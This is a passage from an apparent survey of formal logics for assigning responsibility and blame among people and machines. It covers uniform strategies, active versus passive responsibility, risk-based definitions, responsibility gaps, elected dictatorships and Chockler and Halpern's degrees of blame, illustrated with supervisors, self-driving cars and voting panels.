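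Sometimes only a group of agents meets the conditions. In an example that Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone gets there first and breaks it. Neither could have saved the bottle alone, because the other's stone would have broken it, but they could have saved it together. The pair is therefore responsible.

### What the agents knew

Now bring back the supervisor whose screen looks the same in two different situations. One is an ordinary alarm, and in the other the machine is halfway through an evasive manoeuvre. If the machine acts, the results are:

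| Situation | Supervisor presses stop | Supervisor allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | safe | harm |
| Evasive manoeuvre | harm | safe |

Suppose the alarm is an ordinary one, the supervisor allows the machine to act, and harm follows. Pressing stop would have prevented it, so the supervisor meets the three conditions. But the supervisor had no way of knowing this. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore also require that the group knew which strategy would work. For the supervisor (s) alone, the first two conditions become

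harm ∧ Y ∃d K_s [s does d] ¬harm.

Y means "at the previous step". The last part of the formula means that if the supervisor does d, harm does not follow, whatever the machine does. Because ∃d comes before K_s, a single action must prevent harm in every situation the supervisor considers possible. Neither stop nor allow does this, so the supervisor has no uniform strategy and is not responsible.

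The machine is still responsible if it can tell the two situations apart, because it could have held. If the harm instead occurs during the manoeuvre because the supervisor pressed stop, neither is responsible alone. Only the pair is responsible, because the combination "the machine holds and the supervisor allows" is safe in both situations.

Naumov and Tao make the same argument with a traffic accident. A self-driving truck approaches an intersection where it has to yield to a car, and its brakes fail. It flashes its lights and sends distress signals by radio to other self-driving vehicles. The driver of the car sees the lights but cannot receive the radio signal. She knows that either slowing down or speeding up will avoid a collision, but which one depends on the truck's exact speed:

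| Truck's speed | Car slows down | Car speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| low | collision | no collision |
| high | no collision | collision |

The truck is moving slowly, the car's driver slows down, and the vehicles collide. She could have prevented the collision by acting differently, but Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would find her responsible, and under their definition she is not to blame. If the car is also self-driving and has received the truck's speed by radio, it is to blame if it slows down, even though the vehicles move exactly as before.

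Under this definition, an agent that is to blame for an outcome always knew beforehand that it would be to blame if the outcome occurred. Naumov and Tao include this in their logic as an axiom called Knowledge of Fairness.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a group's knowledge. Naumov and Tao pool what the members know. If we add the truck to the model as an agent that knows its own speed, the truck and the driver are jointly to blame for the collision, even though the truck had no way to tell her its speed. Together they have the knowledge and the control needed to prevent it, since the truck knows the speed and the driver controls the car. Gladyshev and colleagues require every member to know that the joint plan works, so under their definition the group is not responsible. Their definition seems better suited to systems of people and machines, where the necessary information often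 exists but doesn't reach the person who needs it.

### Looking back through a history

A driver could try to escape blame by switching off her receiver. Models with a single round of choices cannot represent this, because they treat her knowledge as fixed. In the framework of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, a group is responsible if, at some point in the history that led to the outcome, it had a uniform strategy to avoid the outcome and no smaller group within it did. The driver is responsible because, before she switched off the receiver, she could have left it on and acted on the information it provided.

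In the main example, four leaders visit a king. N has a pill with 1 gram of poison, and E has one with 3 grams. W and S have pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote, which neutralizes the poison gram for gram but is just as deadly by itself. The king dies if 4 grams of either substance are left after the two neutralize each other. N and E can reach his wine first, then W and S, and each acts without knowing what the others do. All four drop their pills into the cup, which leaves 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

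No leader alone could have guaranteed his survival. The smallest groups that could have done so were N and S, E and S, W and S, and N, E and W together. For example, N and S only had to keep their pills, because then at most 3 grams of either substance could have been left.

A model checker can test this kind of responsibility with a variant of ATL that allows only uniform strategies. It first confirms that harm is true at the end of the history. Then it looks for an earlier state where ⟨⟨group⟩⟩ G ¬harm is true but the same formula is false for every smaller group. In the three-state example, it finds the supervisor responsible by checking that harm occurred, that the supervisor could have prevented it at the start, and that harm was not already ruled out.

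Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, point out a flaw in the framework, which requires the strategy to be uniform but tests it only from the state the system was actually in. "Always press stop" is uniform, since it picks the same action everywhere, and it prevents harm in an ordinary alarm. The framework therefore counts the supervisor who could not tell the two situations apart as responsible, which is presumably not what Yazdanpanah and colleagues intended. Baier and colleagues require the strategy to work from every state that looks the same to the group as the actual one.

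This stricter test can also give odd results. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss an old puzzle about a traveller who needs water to cross a desert. One enemy can poison the traveller's canteen. Another, who doesn't know whether the water is poisoned, can then empty it. Suppose the first enemy does nothing and the second empties the canteen, so the traveller dies of thirst. By the stricter test, the second enemy is not responsible on his own, because he didn't know that leaving the water would save the traveller. Only the two enemies together are responsible, although one of them did nothing.

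### Active responsibility

The second enemy seems guilty because he made sure that the traveller would die, whatever he could or could not have prevented. Active responsibility, which logicians also call "seeing to it", captures this idea. Naumov and Tao, in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, define it with two conditions:

- The agent's action guarantees the outcome in every situation the agent considers possible.
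- As far as the agent knows, the outcome was not inevitable.

Without the second condition, everyone would count as responsible for the fact that 2 + 2 = 4. The enemy who empties the canteen meets both conditions.

In the three-state example, neither the supervisor nor the machine is actively responsible for the harm. The machine does not guarantee harm by acting, because the supervisor could press stop, and the supervisor does not guarantee it by allowing, because the machine could hold. But if somebody has cut the wire behind the stop button and the machine knows this, the machine is actively responsible whenever it acts.

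Naumov and Tao compare the two kinds of responsibility in executions by shooting:

| Who shoots | Is each shooter passively responsible? | Is each shooter actively responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| One person | yes | yes |
| A squad, all with live rounds | no | yes |
| A squad in which at least one rifle has a blank, and nobody knows which | no | no |

In a firing squad with only live rounds, no shooter can save the prisoner by refusing, but each knows that their own shot is enough to kill. If one shooter is given a blank without anyone knowing who has it, none of them can be certain of this. The shooters can tell afterwards from the recoil whether they had the blank, but only what they knew when they fired counts.

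Passive responsibility can be defined in terms of active responsibility, at least in one-shot games. Write ST_a φ for "agent a sees to it that φ". Naumov and Tao prove that agent a is passively responsible for φ exactly if

φ ∧ ST_a ¬ST_a ¬φ.

To see why, let φ be harm and a be the supervisor who allowed it. By pressing stop, the supervisor would have seen to the absence of harm. By choosing allow, the supervisor saw to it that they did not see to the absence of harm, and harm occurred.

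Conversely, no formula built from passive responsibility and knowledge can express active responsibility. Naumov and Tao show this with two games in which Alice has three actions, a, b and c. In both games, a always leads to result 1, while c may lead to result 1 or result 2. The games differ only in b, which works like a in the first and like c in the second. Suppose Alice picks b and gets result 1. Her action guaranteed that result only in the first game, so only there is she actively responsible for it. Passive responsibility depends on the outcome and on which actions were available, but not on which action the agent took. In both games Alice has an action that guarantees result 1 and none that rules it out, so every formula about passive responsibility and knowledge has the same truth value in both.

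When agents move one after another, responsibility can depend on the order in which they move. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) illustrates this with clemency for a prisoner in Montana. Under the procedure that still applied in 2014, a board could deny the request or recommend it, and the governor could grant clemency only if the board recommended it. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is passively responsible for the prisoner staying in prison. The board is not, because it had no way to make the governor agree. If the governor decided first, the roles would be reversed.

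Shi argues that active responsibility requires more in such games. The agent must have been able to guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that ruled out the last alternative. If a doctor leaves a dying patient untreated for six days and then gives a treatment that is certain to work, the doctor is not actively responsible for the recovery in this sense, because the patient might have died in the meantime.

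With this definition, neither form of responsibility can be expressed in terms of the other. A small example shows how Naumov and Tao's formula fails. Suppose the machine can either act at once, which causes harm, or ask the supervisor, who can allow or stop it. The machine asks, the supervisor allows it to act, and harm follows. The supervisor is passively responsible because they could have prevented the harm when asked. But they could not have guaranteed safety from the start, since the machine might have acted without asking. No choice by the supervisor would therefore count as seeing to safety, so the formula is false. Shi proves that no other formula would work either, so a verifier interested in both kinds of responsibility has to check them separately.

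### Before and after the event

Everything so far has been about backward responsibility, which a verifier assigns once the result is known. Designers need forward responsibility, which they can assess before anyone acts. Baier and colleagues study both in extensive-form games. These are trees in which one player moves at a time, chance can also make moves, and states that a player cannot tell apart belong to the same information set. They define three notions:

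- A group is forward responsible if it has a strategy from the start that rules out the outcome, and no smaller part of it does.
- A group is strategically backward responsible if, at some point in the run that led to the outcome, it had a strategy that it knew would prevent it, and no smaller part of it did.
- A group is causally backward responsible if different behaviour on its part would have prevented the outcome, given the strategies the others were in fact following, and no smaller part of it could have made this difference. What the group knew does not matter.

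An example with three guards shows how these kinds of responsibility differ. A prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Guard 2 doesn't know whether guard 1 has loaded the gun, but guard 3 knows everything that has happened. Before anyone acts, two groups are forward responsible: guards 1 and 3, and guards 2 and 3. Now suppose guard 1 loads, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 fires. Guard 3 alone is strategically responsible, because guard 3 had the last clear chance to keep the prisoner alive.

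Causal responsibility depends on what guard 3 would have done if the others had acted differently. If guard 3 would have fired anyway, nobody else is causally responsible. But if guard 3 would not have fired unless guard 1 had loaded the gun, guard 1 is causally responsible too. This makes causal responsibility hard to establish in practice, because logs don't record what someone would have done. Shi notes that an investigator may be able to observe the strategy of a pre-programmed agent. A person's strategy can't be looked up in a similar way.

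Baier and colleagues connect the forward and backward notions with a theorem. A group is forward responsible exactly if, for every run that ends in the outcome, it contains a strategically responsible group, and no smaller group has this property. So a designer who proves that a supervisor and a machine can jointly prevent harm has also proved that whenever harm occurs, the supervisor, the machine or the pair will have been strategically responsible for it. The theorem assumes that agents never forget what they have seen and done. Baier and colleagues consider this reasonable for short interactions, but it is less plausible for a supervisor at the end of a long shift. They also assume that members of a group share what they know, which has the drawback we saw with the truck and the driver.

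"Responsibility" can also mean a duty, as when the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* mentions a lawyer's responsibility to a client. Forward responsibility in Baier and colleagues' sense is only a power, and a group can have it without a duty to use it.

In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini model agents that reason about their own responsibility before they act. An agent anticipates responsibility if its plan could make it responsible in at least one situation it considers possible, given what the other agents might do. In their example, an automated car approaches a junction and doesn't know whether a second car has already crossed. If both move at the same time, they collide. The first car therefore anticipates passive responsibility for a collision if it plans to move at once, but not if it plans to wait.

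Avoiding passive responsibility can help agents coordinate. Parker and colleagues prove that agents will reach a shared goal, even without communicating, if the goal is achievable and each agent follows a plan that could not make it passively responsible for missing that goal. However, the designer has to choose the goal carefully. If both cars wait forever, they never collide, but each is then actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

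Parker and colleagues use a looser test of passive responsibility than Naumov and Tao. An agent is responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by acting differently, with the actual situation and the other agents' actions held fixed. Under this test, the driver facing the truck is responsible for any collision, whether she slowed down or sped up. Both plans therefore carry anticipated responsibility, and trying to avoid it doesn't help her choose between them.

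### Does responsibility require an alternative?

The definitions of passive responsibility all assume that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Philosophers call this the principle of alternative possibilities. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) and *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) both credit the principle to Harry Frankfurt. This is a little misleading, because Frankfurt stated the principle in order to argue against it in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969).

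Frankfurt's counterexample, which *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* recounts, involves two men, Black and Jones. Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere, so he will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. In the version in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, Black would have manipulated him into shooting Smith.

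A cut wire can remove a supervisor's ability to prevent harm, just as Black removes Jones's ability to act otherwise in Frankfurt's example. Suppose the supervisor sees the alarm, doesn't care, and lets the machine go on. Unknown to the supervisor, the stop button is disconnected, so pressing it would have changed nothing. Because the supervisor had no strategy to prevent the harm, the model does not count them as passively responsible, though most people would probably still blame them.

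Yazdanpanah and colleagues respond to Frankfurt with the case of someone who shoots another person under the influence of medication. The shooter has no strategy to avoid the shooting and so is not responsible, which fits the view that responsibility requires agency. But the medication controls what the shooter does, whereas Black never interferes with Jones, so the response doesn't answer Frankfurt's objection. A better answer is that these logics measure power, not moral responsibility. If an engineer wants to know whether a different choice by the supervisor would have prevented the harm, the correct answer is no, because the wire was cut.

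Active responsibility is another way to count Jones as responsible. Naumov and Tao require that the action guarantee the outcome, but only that the outcome was avoidable as far as the agent knew. They chose this weak avoidability condition so that someone who shoots a terminally ill person, without knowing that the person is about to die anyway, still sees to the death. Likewise, poisoning Smith guarantees his death, and Jones, who doesn't know about Black, thinks Smith would otherwise live. Jones is therefore actively responsible, though not passively responsible. The careless supervisor is not actively responsible, because allowing the machine to act does not guarantee harm. This is a serious limitation, since people who supervise machines often fail by not acting.

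The verifier can also describe the outcome more precisely. The supervisor could not have prevented the harm, but by pressing stop they could have prevented the outcome "harm occurred and the supervisor did not press stop". Some philosophers defend the principle in a similar way, arguing that Jones could not avoid the action but could have avoided doing it on his own. Their opponents reply that such a slight alternative, a "flicker of freedom", is not enough to make anyone morally responsible. This objection matters less for verification, because pressing stop when the alarm sounds is the supervisor's job, and it is worth checking whether they did it even when it would not have helped.

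### What the definitions leave out

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion* describes a real accident involving the uncle of one of its authors. He braked for a yellow light, and the lorry behind him hit his car and injured him. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to prevent the collision, even by braking, but the uncle could have prevented it by driving on. By the three conditions, the uncle is therefore the only person responsible, even though he was the one injured and was trying to obey the law.

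The problem arises partly from when the model starts. If it starts a minute earlier, the lorry driver can keep a greater distance and so also counts as responsible. The definitions also do not account for duty, because they treat every available action as an alternative, whether or not the agent was allowed or obliged to take it. A modeller could remove forbidden actions before running the check, but would first have to decide what each agent was permitted to do.

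Excuses raise a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects the principle with everyday defences such as "I had no choice". Under the definitions, this defence works only if it is literally true. If a manager has threatened to fire anyone who stops the machine, the supervisor may well say "I had no choice", but is still responsible because the button worked. The drawbacks of the alternative make no difference either. Gladyshev and colleagues observe that a self-driving car that has an accident at its normal speed counts as responsible, because it could have stopped at a parking lot instead.

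Intention is missing too. A supervisor who maliciously lets the machine act gets the same verdict as one who lets it act after an honest misjudgment, if both had the same options and knowledge. Baier and colleagues deliberately leave out intent and values, and therefore avoid the word "blameworthiness". *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) adds intentions and obligations to a logic of action and knowledge, so it can separate causing an outcome from knowing about it and from being motivated to bring it about. The paper leaves open whether any algorithm can decide which of the logic's formulas are satisfiable, and how suitable the logic is for implementation.

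Finally, the first condition requires the outcome to have occurred. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) notes that the law also recognizes attempts, where someone is responsible even though no harm resulted. If the supervisor deliberately lets the machine continue, hoping it will hurt someone, but by luck no one is hurt, none of these definitions makes the supervisor responsible for anything.

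## When can harm or danger occur with nobody responsible?

Under the three-condition definition, an agent is responsible for a harm only if it had a strategy that was certain to prevent that harm. If the supervisor's stop button fails once in every hundred presses, pressing it does not guarantee safety. A supervisor who ignores an alarm is therefore not responsible for the harm that follows, even though pressing the button would almost certainly have prevented it.

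The requirement is also a problem when several agents decide together and none of them controls the result. Researchers use the term "responsibility gap" or "responsibility void" when a harm occurs and no single agent is responsible for it.

### When every option carries some risk

Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of a health adviser who has to choose a treatment. The patient's probability of dying is 60% without treatment, 55% with treatment A, 30% with B and 10% with C. No choice is certain to save the patient, so under the usual definition the adviser is never responsible for the death, even if they prescribe A instead of C.

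Their remedy is to compare risks. A group G is responsible for not choosing the safest option if

A group G is responsible for the danger of φ if the probability of φ is now at least some threshold r, everyone in G knew one step earlier of a particular joint action by G that would have kept the probability below r, and no smaller group within G knew of such an action of its own: ∃r ( Pr(φ) ≥ r ∧ Y ( ∃d E_G [G does d] Pr(φ) < r ∧ ∀H⊂G ¬∃d E_H [H does d] Pr(φ) < r ) ).

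φ is the harm, and Pr(φ) is its probability given the actions the agents have just taken. Y means "at the previous step", and E_G means "everyone in G knows". The formula is true if the risk is now at least r, group G had a joint action that all its members knew would bring the risk below r, and no smaller group H had such an action.

If the adviser prescribes A, the risk is 0.55, so take r = 0.55. The adviser is responsible because they knew that C would lower the risk to 0.1, which is below r. The same argument works for B with r = 0.3. If the adviser prescribes C, r can be at most 0.1, and no treatment lowers the risk below 0.1, so the adviser is not responsible.

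This definition is too strict for some situations. In the second example, a self-driving car on a highway can hold its speed, speed up or stop at a parking lot. In the model, its risk of an accident is 0.001 if it holds its speed, 0.005 if it speeds up and 0 if it stops. (The description of the example gives these numbers as percentages, but only their order affects the verdicts.) Under this definition, a car that simply keeps driving is responsible for not stopping, because stopping is the safest option.

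Gladyshev and colleagues therefore define responsibility for increasing risk as well:

∃r ( Pr(φ) > r ∧ Y ( Pr(φ) = r ∧ ∃d E_G [G does d] Pr(φ) ≤ r ∧ ∀H⊂G ¬∃d E_H [H does d] Pr(φ) ≤ r ) ).

Now r is the risk before the choice. The group is responsible if the risk has risen above r and the group knew how to keep it from rising. The two definitions give these verdicts:

| Choice | Risk before | Risk after | Responsible for not choosing the safest option? | Responsible for increasing risk? |
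|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser: treatment A | 0.6 | 0.55 | yes | no |
| Adviser: treatment B | 0.6 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Adviser: treatment C | 0.6 | 0.1 | no | no |
| Car: hold speed | 0.001 | 0.001 | yes | no |
| Car: speed up | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| Car: stop | 0.001 | 0 | no | no |

The second definition suits the car but is too lenient for the adviser, who can prescribe A, the worst of the three treatments, without being responsible for anything. This verdict depends on using the 60% risk without treatment as the baseline. If the analyst instead uses the 10% risk under the best available care, both A and B increase the risk. The logic doesn't determine which baseline is right, so the analyst has to justify the choice.

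Another option is to allow a tolerance ε by replacing Pr(φ) ≥ r in the first definition with Pr(φ) ≥ r + ε. With a tolerance of 0.001, the car can hold its speed without being responsible but is still responsible if it speeds up, which seems right. Gladyshev and colleagues also discuss a definition from their earlier work, under which a group is responsible if the risk exceeds a fixed threshold and the group could have kept it at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the adviser is responsible for prescribing A or B. With a threshold of 0.05, the adviser is never responsible, because even C's risk exceeds it. They consider fixed thresholds too limited, since laws against endangering people usually don't state a number.

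### Danger without harm

Both new definitions use φ only inside a probability, so an agent can be responsible even if the harm doesn't occur. The model has one state where the patient survives treatment A and another where the patient dies after it. The same action leads to both states, so the probability of death is 0.55 in both and the adviser is equally responsible. Under the usual definition, a car that speeds up is responsible if it crashes but not if it arrives safely. Gladyshev and colleagues compare their approach to laws against reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it, which apply even if nobody gets hurt.

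Under these definitions, responsibility does not depend on how chance events turn out, but it can still depend on what the other agents happen to do. Suppose the supervisor, whose stop button fails once in a hundred presses, ignores the alarm. If the machine acts, the probability of harm is 1, and pressing stop would have kept it at or below 0.01, so the supervisor is responsible for not choosing the safest option. If the machine does not act, the probability of harm is 0, and the supervisor is not responsible for any risk, despite having behaved in the same way.

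### What is proved about the logic

Gladyshev and colleagues prove that their logic has a complete set of axioms, from which every formula that is true in all models can be derived. They also prove that an algorithm can decide whether a formula is true in at least one model, and that model-checking time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula.

The formulas can become very long, though, because "there is a joint action d" is shorthand for a list of every joint action. With two options per agent, this list doubles with each agent added to the group. The model is a tree, so it also grows quickly with the number of steps. Each formula covers a fixed number of past steps, because the logic cannot express "at some point in the past".

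Most logics of probability cannot compare the risk of harm after one choice with the risk of the same harm after another. Gladyshev and colleagues allow only a finite list of probabilities, so that the comparison can be made by checking each value of r. They point out that people often assess risks in a few categories, as when a medicine's leaflet lists a side effect as affecting fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. But the list must be fine enough. For example, with a tolerance of 0.05, the adviser is responsible for prescribing B only if the list contains a value above 0.1 and no higher than 0.25.

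### When nobody could have known better

Comparing risks does not help if all options look equally dangerous. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* describes two automated cars heading towards each other. They avoid a crash only if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left, and neither sees what the other is doing.

The paper proposes numerical measures of how much an agent contributed to a bad outcome. One measures risk-taking, which is how far an action could fall short of the best available one in the worst case. Each car scores 1, the maximum, whichever way it swerves. Another measures negligence by subtracting the risk that the agent could not avoid, and each car scores 0. So a car that could not have done better is still to blame under the first measure, while neither car is to blame under the second, even if they crash.

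No measure can avoid this dilemma. The paper proves that the following three requirements are incompatible:

- The same action gets the same score in situations that the agent cannot tell apart.
- An action that secures a good outcome, when every other action would lead to a bad one, scores 0.
- An action that secures a bad outcome, when every other action would lead to a good one, scores 1.

To see why, suppose the first car has swerved left. Then left is the safe choice for the second car and must score 0. If the first car has swerved right, left leads to a crash and must score 1. But the second car cannot tell these situations apart, so left must get the same score in both.

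*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) reports a similar problem with one of its measures, which avoided responsibility voids but sometimes assigned responsibility to a group no matter what the group did. Correcting this brought some voids back. An engineer who finds a void should probably change the system rather than the definition, for example by letting the cars exchange signals or making them always swerve right.

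### When several agents decide together

Suppose two doctors and a diagnostic program vote in secret on whether to discharge a patient, and the majority decides. All three vote yes, and the patient dies at home. None of them could have changed the result alone, because the other two votes were enough. Any two of them could have prevented it together. By the usual definition, each of the three pairs is responsible, but no individual is. (A team that leaves a task unfinished can be in the same position.)

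Even if the vote is two to one, nobody is individually responsible. Either yes voter would have changed the result by voting no, but neither could have guaranteed a different result beforehand, since the other two might both have voted yes.

Making decisions one after another often helps avoid harm for which nobody is responsible, because those who decide later know more. In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. They choose red, white and blue without consulting each other, and the judges disqualify them. Nobody is responsible, since none of them could have guaranteed a match. But if Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

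For the hospital panel, an open vote closes only part of the gap. If the first two voters disagree, the third decides alone and is responsible for the result. If the first two both vote yes, the third vote makes no difference. The second voter could have voted no, but this would only have passed the decision to the third, so there is still a gap when the panel is unanimous.

### Elected dictatorships

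Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, determine exactly which procedures for yes-or-no decisions have no gap, assuming that everyone knows what has happened so far. They model a procedure as a tree. At each point some or all of the agents act, their joint choice determines the next point, and every path ends in yes or no. Two definitions are needed:

- An agent is a dictator at some point in the procedure if, from there on, the agent has a strategy that guarantees yes and also one that guarantees no, whatever the others do.
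- A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every path through it passes a point at which some agent is a dictator.

Their theorem is that a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. This means that, however events unfold, some agent at some point has full control of the result. It can be a different agent on each path, and no actual election is needed. In the open vote, the third voter is a dictator if the first two disagree. If they agree, there is no dictator, and the gap occurs only in this case.

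In another example, a dean can either decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes in secret. No committee member is ever responsible, but the dean is responsible for every result, including the committee's, because the dean could have decided the other way at the start. This is an elected dictatorship with the dean as the only dictator. A commander who delegates a decision to a panel of machines would be in the same position.

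For one half of the proof, suppose an agent was a dictator at some point. It could have forced the opposite result, so it is responsible for the one that occurred. For the other half, suppose a procedure has no gap, but one path through it never reaches a dictator.

1. Somebody is responsible for the result of this path, so there must be a first point on it at which some agent can force a result. Call the agent a, and say that the result is "no".
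2. Agent a is not a dictator there, so it cannot force "yes".
3. Now let a follow its strategy for "no" from this point on. At each step, the others can act in such a way that a does not gain the power to force "yes". The procedure ends in "no".
4. After the point in step 1, nobody had the power to force "yes". Agent a never gained it, and nobody else can have had it while a could force "no", because two agents cannot both be able to force opposite results.
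5. Before that point, nobody could force anything. So nobody is responsible for this "no", which contradicts the assumption that the procedure has no gap.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires somebody to be responsible for every result, good or bad. In Naumov and Tao's example, the American rule for launching nuclear missiles, the President must give the order and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so nobody can turn both. All three people are responsible for a launch, because each could have prevented it, but nobody is responsible if the missiles are not launched, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. Someone who fears only a wrongful launch would say that this procedure has no gap.

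*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion* considers responsibility only for harmful outcomes, and finds that many procedures have no gap even though nobody is a dictator. The three-state example has no gap because the supervisor and the machine can each prevent harm but neither can force it. The theorem is a serious obstacle mainly when either answer can cause harm, such as when a hospital could discharge a patient too early or keep them too long.

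It also fails if there are more than two possible results. Suppose a doctor rules out one of three treatments, and a program then picks one of the other two. Whichever treatment the patient gets, the doctor is responsible, because the doctor could have ruled it out. Yet neither the doctor nor the program can force a particular treatment from the start.

### When the agents don't know everything

An agent can have full control of a result without knowing how to use that control. Naumov and Tao illustrate this with drawing straws, which two candidates for a county council seat in Northumberland did in 2017 after a tied vote. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one. Like the driver facing the truck, Bob can bring about either result but doesn't know how, so he is not responsible for losing.

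If only strategies that an agent knows how to carry out count, the theorem's necessary and sufficient conditions differ. An informed dictator knows how to force either result, while a half-informed dictator knows how to force one and has some way, perhaps without knowing it, to force the other. (Naumov and Tao call them epistemic and semi-epistemic dictators.) Having an informed dictator on every path is enough to rule out a gap, but having a half-informed one on every path is only necessary. For example, if Bob can also concede, he knows how to lose and has a way to win, so he is a half-informed dictator. But if he draws the losing straw, nobody is responsible, because nobody knew how to make him win.

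A designer therefore can't close a responsibility gap just by giving a supervisor the final say. If the supervisor can't tell an ordinary alarm from an evasive manoeuvre, the designer also has to improve the display.

### What it costs to close the gap

An elected dictatorship undermines shared control. Hospitals and armies often require several people to agree so that no single person's error or malice can determine the outcome. If a designer also wants to avoid having more than one responsible agent, even more shared control is lost. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures in which agents take turns and see all earlier moves. They prove that such a procedure can avoid shared responsibility only if it is an elected dictatorship, and that with just two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. So if a person and a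 machine use such a procedure and at most one of them may be responsible for each result, one of them must be able to decide the result alone.

The theorems also don't distinguish between people and machines. If the diagnostic program has the final say, there is no responsibility gap in the logical sense, but there is one in a sense that philosophers discuss, because the only responsible agent is a program that may not be a moral agent. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion* suggests that responsibility for a machine's actions should for now probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. Designers who want a person to be responsible have to check that the dictator on every path is a person.

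Some researchers think it is enough to hold groups responsible. This closes the gap almost by definition, because if all the agents together could have prevented the harm, and knew how, some smallest group among them could have too. In the hospital vote, each pair is such a group. *Higher-Order Responsibility* objects that this can create a "circle of blame", in which each member blames the others. A court or an insurer that must deal with individuals would then still need a way to assign responsibility to the pair's individual members.

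The paper proposes asking who is responsible for the gap. An agent is second-order responsible if the harm occurred, nobody was responsible for it in the ordinary sense, and the agent could have ensured that this did not happen. In the open hospital vote, there is a gap whenever the first two voters both say yes. Either of them could have avoided it by voting no, because the third voter would then have been responsible for any discharge. So both are second-order responsible and the third voter is not. If nobody is second-order responsible either, the same question can be asked about that gap, and so on. The paper proves that if n agents each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible at order n or below. However, this doesn't help with a secret vote, where no single voter can rule out the gap.

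*An Axiomatic Approach* leaves out probabilities for other agents' choices because they would be hard to justify and agents could use them as excuses. A voter who was sure that the others would vote no could claim that a yes vote was harmless. With such probabilities, one could treat the other voters in a secret vote as a source of chance. Suppose each of the other two votes yes with probability 1/2. If you vote yes, the discharge goes ahead unless both of them vote no, so its probability is 3/4. If you vote no, it goes ahead only if both vote yes, so its probability is 1/4. Everyone who voted yes would then be responsible for not choosing the safest option.

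Naumov and Tao conclude that a procedure without a dictator can avoid gaps only if other forms of responsibility count as well. Active responsibility is a good candidate if the procedure gives its members vetoes. Suppose the hospital discharges a patient only if both doctors and the program agree. If they discharge the patient too early, each of them is passively responsible, because each could have prevented it. If they keep the patient too long, everyone who voted no is actively responsible, because a single no vote guarantees that the patient stays. Somebody is therefore responsible for every result, although nobody is a dictator, since nobody can force a discharge. A majority vote can leave nobody responsible, because a single vote neither guarantees a result nor prevents one.

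## How is responsibility divided among several people and machines?

When the hospital panel votes unanimously to discharge a patient who then dies, no individual is responsible under the three-condition definition. It seems more natural to call each member partly responsible, but a yes-or-no definition doesn't allow for degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), instead measure responsibility as a number between 0 and 1.

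### Degrees of responsibility

An agent's degree of responsibility depends on how close the agent was to making the difference. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on this agent alone. If the agent did not cause the outcome, the degree is 0.

Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result. So N is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. If Mr. B wins by 6 to 5, each of his six voters could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. Mr. G's voters have a degree of 0. On the hospital panel, one other vote would have to change, so each member has a degree of 1/2.

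This definition ignores what the agents knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a degree of blame, the average of the agent's degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

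The same calculation applies to the supervisor whose screen looks the same in an ordinary alarm and an evasive manoeuvre. Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.9 to an ordinary alarm, and the machine acts in both situations. Letting the machine act then carries a degree of blame of 0.9 for the harm, and pressing stop carries 0.1. If the supervisor presses stop and the situation turns out to be an evasive manoeuvre, the supervisor has a degree of responsibility of 1 but little blame.

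Courts may consider what someone should have known rather than what they knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of this danger, the degree of blame is 0. It is much higher if we calculate it from the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading the literature and measuring the patient's blood pressure.

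Neither degree divides responsibility into shares with a fixed total, which an insurer would need to split a bill. The degrees of responsibility, for example, add up to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote and to 6 after the 6–5 vote.

### Dividing a fixed total

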